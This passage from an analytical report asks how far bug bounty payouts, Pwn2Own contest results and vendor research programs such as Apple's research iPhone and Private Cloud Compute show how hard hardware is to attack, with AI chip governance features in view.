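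- **Register control:** the exploit places the number in one of the processor's small internal storage slots.
- **Reading or writing memory:** the exploit makes the target read from or write to an address that the system has chosen at random.
- **Code execution:** the exploit makes the target jump to such an address, as it would to run the attacker's code.

The attacked software crashes, and the crash log shows which number it was using. Because the number is random, finding it in the right place is good evidence that the researcher controlled the outcome. Apple can check this quickly and approve payment before it has a fix. Researchers can also claim a reward for part of an attack and submit the complete version later, if they do so before Apple releases the update.

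Target Flags make payments easier to compare because code execution in the kernel means the same thing in every report. If two vendors used the same flags, they would be paying for the same result. However, the flags don't measure how much effort an attack takes, since a researcher who captures one in a week proves the same capability as one who needs a year. The flags also test control over software, so they would not detect an attack that reads a secret out of a chip with laboratory equipment.

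### Prices for security chips at Google and Samsung

Google's Titan M and Samsung's Knox Vault are protected components that guard a phone's most sensitive data, such as credentials. Both companies offer rewards for breaking them. In 2026 Google raised its top reward for Titan M from $1 million to $1.5 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Samsung published its current reward list in March 2026.

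| Vendor and attack | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Google: zero-click control of Titan M that persists | $1,500,000 |
| Google: the same, without persistence | $750,000 |
| Samsung: remote control of Knox Vault | $1,000,000 |
| Samsung: local control of Knox Vault | $300,000 |
| Samsung: unlock a phone and extract all data, before its first unlock | $500,000 |
| Samsung: the same, after its first unlock | $200,000 |
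| Apple: extract sensitive data from a locked device | $500,000 |

Google's top price is 50 percent higher than Samsung's, but this doesn't show that Titan M is harder to break. Samsung pays the full amount only for a zero-click exploit that persists, works consistently on the latest flagship phones and reaches credential data inside Knox Vault. Google's published conditions are similar but not identical, and a committee decides the actual amount. Google also raised its price partly to steer researchers toward flaws that automated AI tools find harder to detect, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*.

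Prices within one vendor's list are easier to interpret because the same company set them. Samsung pays two and a half times as much for unlocking a phone that nobody has unlocked since it restarted as for unlocking one that somebody has. The attacker gets the same data either way, so the difference probably reflects how much harder Samsung thinks the first attack is, though that's still only the vendor's opinion.

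Bounties also tend to pay the most for attacks that cost almost nothing to repeat on each additional chip. Under its bounty conditions, Google considers whether an exploit works on many devices or only one, and its reward for bypassing the lock screen covers only software methods that would affect multiple devices. An attack that needs a week of laboratory work on each phone might earn little, even though it could be the cheapest choice for someone who wants to unlock ten phones.

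### What a higher price can mean

The size of a bounty partly reflects what a flaw would cost the vendor. Suppose two companies use the same security chip, one in 100 million phones and the other in 100,000 industrial controllers. The phone maker might reasonably offer a much larger reward because it has far more users to protect, although the chip is the same in both products.

A reward can also be high because reports are rare. Apple had never received a report of a complete, interaction-free bypass of Gatekeeper, the macOS check on downloaded software, so it set a $100,000 reward to attract more research. The lack of reports may mean that Gatekeeper is very strong, but Fitzl says that few researchers focus on the Mac, which would also explain it.

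Strict eligibility rules can also leave a prize unclaimed. In August 2024, Samsung opened a program for its most serious attack scenarios, with rewards of up to $1 million. The first eligible report it received was for a vulnerability that it fixed in March 2026. Samsung attributes the gap to its extensive eligibility requirements. In the meantime, a buyer who saw only the unclaimed prize could easily have mistaken it for evidence of strong hardware.

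A vendor's maximum reward can also be far above what it normally pays. Samsung's largest reward for a single report in 2023 was $57,190, and the average valid report in 2024 and 2025 earned a little over $2,000.

A bounty's price also doesn't have to cover the cost of the attack. Apple estimates that mercenary spyware chains cost millions of dollars to develop, so even a $2 million reward may be less than the development cost. Researchers who claim it may have found a cheaper route or may be motivated by other things, such as reputation. An unclaimed reward is therefore not a reliable lower bound on the cost of an attack. How much can be inferred from one is covered in the section on paid and unclaimed prizes.

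### What exploit brokers offer

Exploit brokers buy undisclosed flaws and resell them, often to governments. Some advertise prices, which can be compared with vendors' bounties for roughly the same capability. At the end of 2019, when Apple's top bounty was $1 million, the broker Zerodium offered up to $2 million for a zero-click attack on an iPhone. In 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone attacks. Google concedes that brokers may pay more than it does, but warns researchers that they are being paid to keep quiet and that buyers may use the flaw against activists and dissidents.

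A broker's customer pays to use an attack in secret, and the attack can lose its value as soon as the vendor fixes the flaw. The price therefore depends on how badly governments want access, as well as on how hard the attack was to develop. Changes in what brokers will buy may be more informative than prices. In 2020 Zerodium temporarily stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit because it had received so many, which suggests that such exploits had become easier to obtain.

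Broker prices are also weak evidence because they are advertised maximums from companies that benefit from publicity, and outsiders rarely see a completed sale. Press estimates are hard to check for the same reason. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) describes a Mac exploit, found by the security startup Bynario, as worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apart from the Gatekeeper reward, Apple's Mac-only prices range from $1,000 to $10,000. If TechSpot's figure is right, the gap would be a strong temptation to sell, but there is no public sale to check the estimate against.

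### What studies of bounties have found

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 Chrome bounties, an average of about $1,160 each, while Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 Firefox bounties, an average of about $3,000. Mozilla paid a fixed amount, whereas Google usually paid less but offered a chance of much more.

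Chrome's larger number of paid reports doesn't show that it was much less secure than Firefox, because Google's pricing might have attracted more people or led the same people to work harder. The study also found that bounties produced only 28 percent of the flaws that Google fixed in Chrome and listed in its advisories, and 24 percent for Firefox. The rest came from other sources, such as the companies' own staff, so a bounty record leaves out most of the flaws a vendor knows about.

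In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson (2020) studied data from two platforms that host bounties for many organizations and found that an average program cost less per year than hiring two more software engineers. A year without serious findings in a program of that size is not very strong evidence of security.

Raising rewards may not increase the number of valid reports much. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used data from the bounty platform HackerOne to estimate this effect. Their median estimate of the price elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, which implies that doubling rewards brings in only about 7 to 15 percent more valid reports. Their data came from ordinary company programs, so the result may not hold for million-dollar phone exploits, where a higher price could decide whether a specialist team starts work.

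More recent figures show how far a vendor can influence its own record. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 people in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 people in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists four invitation-only hacking events that accounted for about $2.9 million of the 2025 total. The June event in Sunnyvale, on cloud services, produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards. These reports came in because Google had invited skilled people to spend time on its cloud products, not because the products had suddenly become weaker.

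### The flood of AI-written reports

Since 2025, AI tools have made bounty records harder to compare over time because they produce many false reports and also find real flaws much faster. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, used to confirm more than 15 percent of the reports to their bounty. By 2025 the share was below 5 percent, according to TechSpot.

Programs have responded in different ways. The Internet Bug Bounty paused new reports, and GitHub introduced tiers that separate verified researchers from everyone else. Google cut the base reward for memory errors in Chrome to $500 and asked for short reports with proof that the flaw exists. Apple may stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated ineligible submissions, including unvalidated AI findings. In June 2026 it also limited how many reports a researcher can have open, with a 30-day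 wait for those who reach the limit (9to5Mac, *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*).

The limit has also delayed real findings. Bynario's seven people reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026 they found more than 50 in three weeks using ChatGPT, but Apple's system initially blocked them when they tried to submit five. Apple says researchers can easily ask for a higher limit, and it contacted Bynario after the *Financial Times* took up the story. Still, the number of flaws in a vendor's record now depends partly on how many reports the vendor is willing to process. A vendor with a strict limit could appear more secure than one without, even if their products were identical.

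The same tools are reducing one-off costs. The security company Calif.io said in May 2026 that it had used an Anthropic model to build a working kernel exploit for a Mac with Apple's M5 chip in five days. The last two versions of Chrome before August 2026 fixed more than 1,000 flaws, more than the previous 23 releases combined. A product with few bounty reports up to 2024 may not have been tested with these tools yet.

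### Comparing two vendors' records

Suppose two AI chip makers run identical bounties for a year. The first pays for 20 equally serious flaws, and the second pays for two of the same severity. The second maker's record looks ten times better.

| | First maker | Second maker |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws paid for | 20 | 2 |
| Hours of outside work, case A | 10,000 | 400 |
| Hours per flaw, case A | 500 | 200 |
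| Hours of outside work, case B | 400 | 10,000 |
| Hours per flaw, case B | 20 | 5,000 |

In a hypothetical comparison of two chip makers, the second may have a cleaner record because its chip is much stronger, or because few people looked, even though its flaws are easier to find. The public record of prices and payments would be the same in both cases. Real programs are even harder to compare because the flaws differ in seriousness and the programs differ in scope.

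Report counts give a little information about how many people are searching for flaws. Google processed 1,774 reports to its cloud program in 2025 and rewarded 143 researchers, according to SecurityWeek (2026), but these figures leave out anyone who searched and submitted nothing. Samsung reports that its valid submissions fell from about 550 a year in 2022 and 2023 to about 450 a year in 2024 and 2025. The average reward rose over the same period, which Samsung welcomes as a sign that researchers are finding more important flaws. The fall in submissions could mean that the phones improved or that fewer people were looking.

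When a vendor confirms and pays for a working exploit, the bounty record is firm evidence that the attack succeeded against a particular version at a particular time. If the researcher then publishes the details, as Roche did for EUCLEAK, a buyer may also learn how long the attack took, what equipment it needed and how much work each further device would require. A buyer can learn more about what an attack requires from one such account than from a year of payment totals. Researchers who spend six months on a chip and find nothing could provide equally useful evidence, but they usually have no report to send, and the vendor may never learn that they tried.

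## Pwn2Own and what a timed contest measures

Bounty records leave out the researchers who try and fail. A timed contest makes some of those failures public, because contestants register to attack a particular product and then make the attempt in front of an audience. The best-known series is Pwn2Own, which began in Vancouver in 2007. The Zero Day Initiative, a program of the security company Trend Micro that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, runs it. The series now includes one event for business software in Berlin, one for phones and home devices in Ireland, and one for cars.

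### One entry from registration to patch

In May 2026, an IBM researcher known as chompie hacked NVIDIA's Container Toolkit on stage in Berlin. The toolkit lets containers, which are packaged programs that run separately from the rest of a machine, use NVIDIA's chips.

Two months earlier, the organizer, the Zero Day Initiative, published its targets and prizes. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) listed 31 targets in 10 categories, with more than $1 million on offer. To win the toolkit prize, a contestant had to start inside a container and run code on the host, the machine underneath it. The rules set this prize at $40,000, but the final schedule listed $50,000, which the organizer paid.

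Contestants registered by email and filled in a form for each target. Registration closed a week before the contest. The day before it began, the organizer drew the order of attempts at random, and chompie got the first try at the toolkit.

On stage, a contestant has half an hour to make up to three tries of ten minutes each. The target runs the latest patched software, normally with its default settings. The exploit usually has to run by itself from a single command.

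chompie's exploit worked and needed only one flaw. A successful contestant immediately gives the organizer the exploit and a white paper that explains each flaw, the preconditions and the steps. If the organizer or the vendor can show that it already knew about a flaw, the entry is a collision and may earn less. chompie's flaw was new, so the organizer paid the full prize.

Anyone who breaks the same product later with a different flaw usually earns less. The next team to break the toolkit received $25,000. Five entries broke Windows 11 and earned $30,000, $15,000, $15,000, $7,500 and $7,500, in that order. The random draw decides who goes first, so a flaw that earned $7,500 may have been as hard to find as the one that earned $30,000, which makes payouts a poor measure of attack cost even within one event.

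Vendors then have 90 days to release a fix before the organizer publishes the details, according to securitypointbreak (2026).

The ten-minute limit applies only to running the finished attack. A success shows that the attack is quick to repeat on another machine with the same setup, so for software, attacking each additional chip takes almost no effort. It shows almost nothing about how much work went into developing the attack. chompie may have spent a weekend or half a year on the flaw, and the required white paper doesn't have to include the hours.

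### The Berlin results

Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, flaws that the vendors didn't know about. The daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) add up to 49 entries.

| Result | Day one | Day two | Day three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with new flaws | 13 | 8 | 5 | 26 |
| Success with a mix of new and known flaws | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Collision | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
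| Failure | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Withdrawal | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| All entries | 22 | 18 | 9 | 49 |

A year earlier, the Berlin event paid $1,078,750 for 28 zero-days (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). The count of 28 is the organizer's, though some coverage gives 29. The next year, the number of zero-days rose by about two thirds but the total paid rose by only a fifth, so the average payment per zero-day fell from about $38,500 to about $27,600.

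This doesn't show that business software became less secure in a year. The organizer put all the AI products in one category with six targets in 2025, then split them into four categories with 13 targets in 2026, and most of these products are young. The average was lower partly because many entries targeted products that someone had already broken.

### The NVIDIA category

One of the four AI categories was only for NVIDIA products, and its three targets were all software. CyberInsider's *Windows 11 and NVIDIA hacked on the first day of Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) explains that one target, Megatron Bridge, helps organizations train and deploy large language models. Another, Dynamo, serves models to users over a network.

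| Target | Full prize | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Container Toolkit | $50,000 | Two successes ($50,000 and $25,000) and one failure |
| Megatron Bridge | $20,000 | Three successes ($20,000, $10,000 and $10,000) and one collision ($2,500) |
| Dynamo | $40,000 | No entry |

The flaws were ordinary programming mistakes. One Megatron Bridge entry exploited an overly permissive list of allowed items, and another exploited a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. The second successful attack on the Container Toolkit used memory that the program had already released.

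Contestants also targeted NVIDIA's software in 2025, when the security company Wiz earned $30,000 for breaking the Container Toolkit. Another team broke Triton, NVIDIA's server for running models, using a flaw that NVIDIA already knew about but hadn't yet fixed. A third team tried to break Triton and failed. Contestants have broken the Container Toolkit in two consecutive years, which suggests that developing an escape does not take skilled teams very much effort.

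A container escape matters a lot to a cloud company that rents the same GPU server to several customers, because one customer could take over the machine. It matters much less to a regulator worried about attacks by a server's owner, who already controls the host and gains nothing by escaping from a container. No entry tried to forge an attestation, extract a chip's identity key or remove a usage limit, and no prize was available for doing so. The target list also had no products from AMD, Intel or any other maker of AI chips, so the results can't be used to compare chip makers, even on software.

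### Same stage, same clock

When two vendors' products are targets in the same contest, the contest has advantages over their bounty records as a way to compare them. Each vendor judges the bounty reports about its own products, whereas one outside organizer judges every Pwn2Own entry. In Berlin, every successful entry had to run the attacker's code on a fully patched target.

The organizer also publishes collisions, which are successful attacks that use at least one flaw somebody had already reported or demonstrated. Bounty programs usually keep their duplicates private. In Berlin, 10 of the 36 successful attacks were collisions, including all four entries against Anthropic's coding agent. A collision can mean that the vendor is good at finding its own flaws or that the flaws are easy to find, but either way the attack worked against the version customers were using.

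A failed attempt at Pwn2Own mostly shows that one team's exploit didn't work within half an hour, perhaps because it was unreliable or because of a small difference in the setup. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists the eight products that withstood an attempt, which were Oracle's AI database, the Container Toolkit, OpenAI Codex, Safari, SharePoint, Red Hat Linux, Firefox and VMware ESXi. Other contestants broke five of the eight during the same three days. ESXi, which runs many virtual computers on one server, withstood an attempt early on Saturday afternoon, but another team broke it a few hours later and won $200,000.

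Oracle's database, Safari and Firefox were the remaining targets, and nobody broke them on stage. One Firefox entry failed, and the contestants withdrew two others. The organizer's results give no reasons for the withdrawals.

### How contestants choose targets

Thirteen of the 31 Berlin targets had no entries. They included Microsoft's Hyper-V, which had the event's largest prize at $250,000, and Google Chrome, with up to $175,000. Both may be so hard to break that even these prizes don't cover the work. Adobe Reader, at $50,000, and the database extension pgvector, at $30,000, also had no entries, and it's hard to tell from outside whether those products are difficult to break or just unattractive targets.

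A lack of entries against a target can quickly stop being useful evidence. Nobody tried to attack Dynamo in Berlin, but when the organizer offered the same $40,000 for it in Ireland five months later, a team signed up.

Prizes also differ for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Amazon Web Services co-sponsored Berlin 2026, which let the organizer raise the reward for Firecracker, Amazon's system for isolating customers' programs, to $100,000. Nobody signed up to attack it. Sponsorship may be good for security, but it gives vendors some influence over which products researchers examine.

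Contestants compete for fame as well as money. Each success earns points toward the title of Master of Pwn, and these points mostly don't shrink in later rounds. A team that wants the title may therefore prefer several fairly easy targets to one very hard one. If a team withdraws an entry, the organizer deducts half the points that entry would have earned.

Nobody outside the teams sees their preparation, and a team that finds nothing and never registers doesn't appear in the results. Bounties have the same gap, although a contest does record the teams that got far enough to register.

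### Galaxy and Pixel, 2025 and 2026

Samsung's Galaxy and Google's Pixel phones show how misleading a contest record can be. At Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2025, a team exploited a Galaxy (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*), and another Galaxy attempt followed the next day. Nobody had yet entered against a Pixel, so a buyer comparing the two phones' contest records that month would have seen a successful attack on the Galaxy and none on the Pixel.

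A year later, the Zero Day Initiative welcomed "our first Pixel entry" on the opening day of *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026), the latest Pwn2Own to date. The contest paid $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days, up from $1,024,750 for 73 the year before.

| | Samsung Galaxy | Google Pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland 2025 | One successful attack, with a second attempt the next day | No entry |
| Ireland 2026 | Two successful attacks on the first day | At least two successful attacks, one with a collision |
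| Full prize for a remote attack in 2026 | $50,000 | $300,000 |

The Galaxy results for 2026 come from iGuRu.gr's *Pwn2Own 2026* (2026). For the Pixel 10, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Ikotas Labs earned $300,000 by chaining several flaws and a Xint team earned $150,000 with an attack that included one collision. *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the total for Pixel exploits as $560,000. That is about 44 percent of the money paid at the event.

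Teams probably turned to Google's phones in 2026 with better tools and more time, since the organizer had more phone entries that year than ever before. The phones probably didn't become much weaker in twelve months. They went unhacked in 2025 mainly because nobody tried to hack them on stage.

The choice of target still carries some information. At the 2026 prizes, a 50 percent chance of breaking the Galaxy is worth $25,000 on average, the same as a chance of just over 8 percent of breaking the Pixel. Yet three teams signed up for remote attacks on the Galaxy on the first day and only one for the Pixel. Contestants apparently thought the Pixel was much harder or would take much longer to prepare for. The organizer may have believed the same when it set the prizes.

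Another explanation is that a working Pixel exploit may be worth more elsewhere, either in Google's own bounty program or to a broker. A researcher who could break both phones might show the Galaxy attack on stage and sell the Pixel attack.

Both phones have a separate security component, but a remote entry can win without touching it by running code through the browser, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or cellular radio. The phone results are therefore weak evidence of how secure Titan M and Knox Vault are.

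### Berlin runs out of slots

Staff have to set up the exact target for each entry, check the research and watch the attack, so the contest can accept only a limited number of entries. Berlin 2026 reportedly filled up for the first time in the contest's 19 years. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) describes a researcher, Ryotkak, who spent three weeks trying to sign up before learning that there was no room. Hackread attributes the demand partly to AI tools that help researchers build exploits faster.

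Some of the rejected researchers reported their findings to vendors or published them. This makes it possible to check the official results against a little of what they missed:

- **Firefox:** nobody broke it on stage, but a rejected researcher who goes by ggwhyp demonstrated a takeover of Firefox on Windows.
- **Oracle's AI database:** the only attempt on stage failed, but the security company FuzzingLabs had a way in.
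- **Docker and KVM:** neither had an entry, but a group called xchglabs had flaws in both among 86 that it had prepared, which also covered NVIDIA products.

Some of these findings might not have met the contest's rules, which require a working exploit rather than just a flaw. But of the three products that survived every attempt in Berlin, Safari is the only one for which no outsider is known to have an attack.

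The rejections could also have affected the accepted entries. If a rejected researcher reports a flaw that a contestant planned to use, and the vendor fixes it before the event, the contestant's exploit stops working. If the vendor knows about the flaw but hasn't fixed it, the entry counts as a collision and wins a smaller prize.

For Pwn2Own Ireland, the Zero Day Initiative changed who could enter. Contestants now need to have earned at least $15,000 from it, except for up to ten newcomers. Each contestant may make at most five entries, and registration closes at 80 entries. The event received more than 60, so the overall cap probably didn't turn anyone away, but the earnings rule may have discouraged some people. That rule favors researchers who already work on the kinds of product the organizer buys flaws in. Specialists in opening chips, who may never have sold it anything, would have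 to compete for the newcomers' places.

The changes also make results harder to compare from year to year. A product could have fewer successful attacks in 2027 because it improved, or because the rules kept out the people who would have broken it.

### Phones, cars and physical access

Of the Pwn2Own events, Ireland comes closest to letting contestants attack a device in their hands. Since 2025, they have been able to attack a locked phone through its USB port, though nobody tried it that year. In 2026 the prize was $35,000 for the Galaxy S26 and $75,000 for the Pixel 10 or iPhone 17, and a researcher from the KAIST Hacking Lab in South Korea registered to attack the Pixel.

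Contestants have the phone but may use only the port its owner would use. Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules, taking the phone apart is out of scope. For smart home and medical devices, contestants can't press any buttons on the product.

Those limits rule out many of the attacks that matter most for governance features. The EUCLEAK attack on the YubiKey required opening the device and spending about a day on analysis, neither of which would fit into a ten-minute attempt. TEE.fail takes only three minutes, but it needs hardware attached to the server's memory, and at the Berlin contest, attacks on servers had to come over the network. The Berlin rules also treat any known side-channel attack on the processor as a previously known flaw, so using one lowers the prize.

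The automotive event, which deals with larger machines, offered over $1 million for 2026, according to *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Gears Up*, a page by its co-host, VicOne. Contestants won about $1 million for attacks on entertainment systems and electric vehicle chargers. When Tesla parts were on the target list in Berlin in 2025, the organizer planned to test them on a bench because an attack on a real car could endanger people nearby. A contest for AI chips could similarly test one accelerator on a board instead of a full server rack. But success at these car events has mostly meant running code on a component, which is weak evidence of how well its chips resist attacks with a laser or a microscope.

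In 2025 Pwn2Own's organizer offered $1 million for taking over a phone through WhatsApp without any action by its user, which Childs called the contest's largest single prize ever. Team Z3's entry drew a lot of attention, but the team withdrew without a demonstration. It later gave its findings to Meta, WhatsApp's owner, and SecurityWeek reported that they were only low-risk flaws. A scheduled entry is therefore not evidence that a working attack exists.

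In 2026 the prize for the same WhatsApp attack was $300,000, 70 percent less than in 2025. Meta had been a partner in the 2025 event, which may help to explain the larger prize that year. Nothing suggests that WhatsApp had become easier to break, and the organizer wrote that it knew the bugs existed. Someone who used the prize to estimate the cost of an attack would have wrongly concluded that the cost had also fallen by 70 percent.

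### Researchers who cannot take part

Chinese teams were among the strongest at Pwn2Own until 2017. In 2018 the Chinese government stopped its researchers from competing in foreign hacking contests, and a domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, began the same year. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also forbidden giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's vendor, whereas Pwn2Own winners must give their exploits to the organizer, Trend Micro. The contest's rules exclude residents of countries under US embargo or sanctions but don't mention China.

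The top two teams at Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026 were DEVCORE, from Taiwan, which won $505,000, and STARLabs, from Singapore, which won $242,500. China has revived its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, under greater secrecy, so outsiders may not learn which products its contestants break.

The absence of Chinese researchers only makes the sample of attackers smaller for most products, but for AI chips it removes some of the most relevant attackers, because much of the smuggling that governance features are meant to stop goes to China. A smuggler there could hire researchers whose skills have never counted toward any chip's record at Pwn2Own, and who may already know cheaper attacks than the ones shown at the contest.

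## Research devices that give outsiders access to locked hardware

Researchers who enter contests or bounties usually attack the same locked product that customers buy. On a retail iPhone, for example, a researcher can't replace the kernel or run programs with full system privileges. To study the parts behind these protections, researchers have to break through them first, and may have to do it again after an update. Some will run out of time or money before they get there. If nobody reports a flaw in the inner parts, they may be very strong, or nobody may have reached them.

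A locked product also discourages people from reporting what they find, because researchers who get in through a flaw in the outer protections lose that access when the vendor fixes it. Some vendors address both problems by giving outsiders a version of the product with some protections already disabled.

### Apple's research iPhone

Apple announced its Security Research Device Program in August 2019 and opened it in July 2020. Apple sent out the first phones that December, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sending Special iPhones to First Participants in Security Research Device Program* (2020).

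The research iPhone differs from a retail one in its fuses, tiny switches in the chip that the maker sets permanently. Apple says the phone runs a special version of its startup software, which checks the fuses and won't run on an ordinary phone. An attacker who obtained the software therefore couldn't use it to open a customer's phone. Borrowers get a command line, can run any tools with any permissions and can modify the kernel. The iPhone 14 Pro version, which Apple offered in 2023, also accepts custom firmware for two components that help protect the kernel's memory and control which code may run. Because the access doesn't depend on a flaw, updates don't remove it, and borrowers can report everything they find without locking themselves out.

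Applicants need a record of finding security flaws, on Apple's products or other modern platforms, and must live in an eligible country. Apple lends a limited number of phones each year for 12 months and may renew the loans. The phones remain Apple's property and can't leave the borrower's premises. Borrowers must promptly report to Apple any flaw they use the phone to find, test or confirm. University teachers can apply for phones to use in their courses.

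For the 2026 round, Apple offered the iPhone 17, which has the company's newest defense against memory errors. The model matters because Apple pays its top bounties only for attacks that work on its latest hardware. Apple set a deadline of October 30, 2026, for applications to the following round.

By August 2023, participants had found 130 serious flaws, and Apple had paid bounties for more than 100 of their reports. The median payment was nearly $18,000, and several reports earned $500,000. Apple didn't say how many phones it had lent or how many hours people spent on them, so these totals can't be used to estimate the cost of an attack. They also don't show how many of the flaws the same people would have found on retail phones. A buyer who compared the 130 flaws with a shorter list from a vendor that lends no research devices would be penalizing Apple for giving researchers more access.

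### Researchers' objections to the terms

The program's 2020 rules let Apple set the date on which a participant could publish a flaw. Until then, the participant couldn't discuss it with anyone else. In IT Pro's *Apple’s new iPhone bug-hunting scheme branded a “poison pill”* (2020), an iPhone hacker said that Apple could take as long as it liked, which might keep a participant silent "essentially forever".

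Ben Hawkes, who led Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, said his team couldn't take part. He complained in Threatpost that the restrictions "seem specifically designed to exclude Project Zero" and others who publish after 90 days. His team had reported more than 350 flaws to Apple, according to Digital Trends. The team said it would keep studying Apple's products without the special phones.

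The duty to report could also extend to flaws that a participant finds on an ordinary phone, because the participant may struggle to prove that the research phone played no part. Joining the program could therefore bring all of that person's iPhone work under its rules.

Apple answered that it would work in good faith to fix each flaw as soon as practical, and that the publication date would usually be the day it released the fix. Some researchers were satisfied. Patrick Wardle of the software company Jamf called the program a good step forward. He expected that the phones wouldn't run custom kernels, but the 2023 phones did.

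Apple has since dropped the sentence about publication dates from the program's web page, but its general bounty rules still forbid disclosure until it has released an update and an advisory. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* instead gives the vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, and the vendor can't extend that deadline by being slow. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so a flaw fixed on day 47 becomes public on day 77.

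The dispute also affects buyers, because teams with fixed disclosure deadlines publish the detailed accounts that best show how much effort and money an attack takes. If a program's terms keep these teams away, the vendor still learns about flaws from the remaining researchers, but outsiders may learn less.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* servers, which process AI requests, are the closest existing case to a data-center AI chip that outsiders can study. Apple promises that its own staff can't read users' data, and administrators have no remote login to the servers. The design is also meant to withstand a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server. A governance feature similarly has to resist the chip's owner.

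Apple keeps a public log of the software that runs on these servers, and it can add entries but can't secretly change them. Before a user's phone sends a request, it checks that the server can attest to running software from the log. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. Researchers can then examine it and confirm that it matches the log. So new software may handle users' requests for up to 90 days before outsiders can study it.

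In October 2024, Apple also released a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can use it without applying. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, most programs run exactly as they do on the servers, but Apple adapted the startup process and the kernel. The environment includes a virtual copy of the Secure Enclave, the component that guards the server's keys. Researchers can modify the software, look for errors and send test requests to a demonstration model. Apple also released source code for some components, including the one that produces attestations, and pays bounties for flaws in the system.

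In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher describes using the environment to find a serious path traversal flaw in the code that sets up the servers. Contestants in Berlin exploited the same kind of flaw in NVIDIA's software. Apple paid $150,000 for the server flaw, which an attacker could have used to write files with full privileges and send some of the server's operating data elsewhere. The attacker would also have needed a privileged position on the network, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw. The researcher didn't need that position to find the flaw, so the work behind the report was only part of what a real attack would have required.

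A virtual machine has no real chip to probe, so researchers can't use it to test the physical defenses. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components during manufacturing, fits a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server arrives at the data center. It argues that these steps would make a hardware attack at scale "prohibitively expensive" and likely to be discovered. The research tools give outsiders no way to check Apple's claim about the cost per chip. Apple also commissions an independent audit of the controls on its setup process. Such an audit can establish whether staff followed the procedures, but not how much it would cost to defeat them.

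In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centers. The new servers combine NVIDIA's Confidential Compute with protected modes in Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so breaking one vendor's part isn't enough to defeat it (InfoQ, *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, 2026).

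In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software for these servers and to give researchers access to live ones in a "research mode" through its bounty program. As of October 9, 2026, Apple hadn't posted the details. If it keeps the promise, outsiders will be able to test attestation on working NVIDIA hardware. They would probably connect over a network, much as participants did on a test platform run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Remote access would help them find software flaws, but they would need physical access to a GPU to try a voltage glitch on it.

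### Microsoft's Azure Sphere challenge

In 2020, Microsoft ran a three-month challenge on Azure Sphere, a system for securing internet-connected devices that consists of a chip, an operating system and a cloud service. Microsoft (2020) offered $100,000 each for running code on Pluton, the chip's security component, and in Secure World, a protected area that supervises the rest of the system. Smaller prizes covered other goals, such as faking the attestation that shows a device is running proper software. The challenge excluded physical attacks.

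More than 3,500 people applied, and Microsoft reports that 70 researchers from 21 countries took part. They received a development kit, documentation and weekly office hours, and could contact the engineers directly. The kernel's source code was already public. Contestants could also start by running their own application on the device, whereas a real attacker would first have to take over a customer's application.

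| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports | 40 |
| Reports that led to improvements | 30 |
| Reports that earned a bounty | 16 |
| Total paid | $374,300 |

These figures come from Microsoft's *Why we invite security researchers to hack Azure Sphere*. The largest payment was $48,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out Over $374,000 for Azure Sphere Vulnerabilities*, so nobody won either of the $100,000 prizes.

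McAfee's team earned almost half of the money. The team's *Our Experiences Participating in Microsoft’s Azure Sphere Bounty Program* lists six findings worth $169,300 in total, which the team planned to give to charity. Starting from a locked device, the team gained full control of the main operating system, but it wrote that attestation and the secure core were "still holding strong".

The unclaimed prizes are weaker evidence for the security of Pluton and Secure World than they appear, because the rules made both hard to test, according to another strong team. Bozzato, Lilith and McDaniel explain in *Cisco Talos reports 16 vulnerabilities in Microsoft Azure Sphere's sponsored research challenge* that a researcher could test these inner parts only by first gaining high privileges on the device or by building an emulator. Both took up much of the three months. Microsoft fixed the reported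 flaws in monthly updates, and the July update closed every known route to high privileges, leaving the team no practical way to test the inner parts on a running device.

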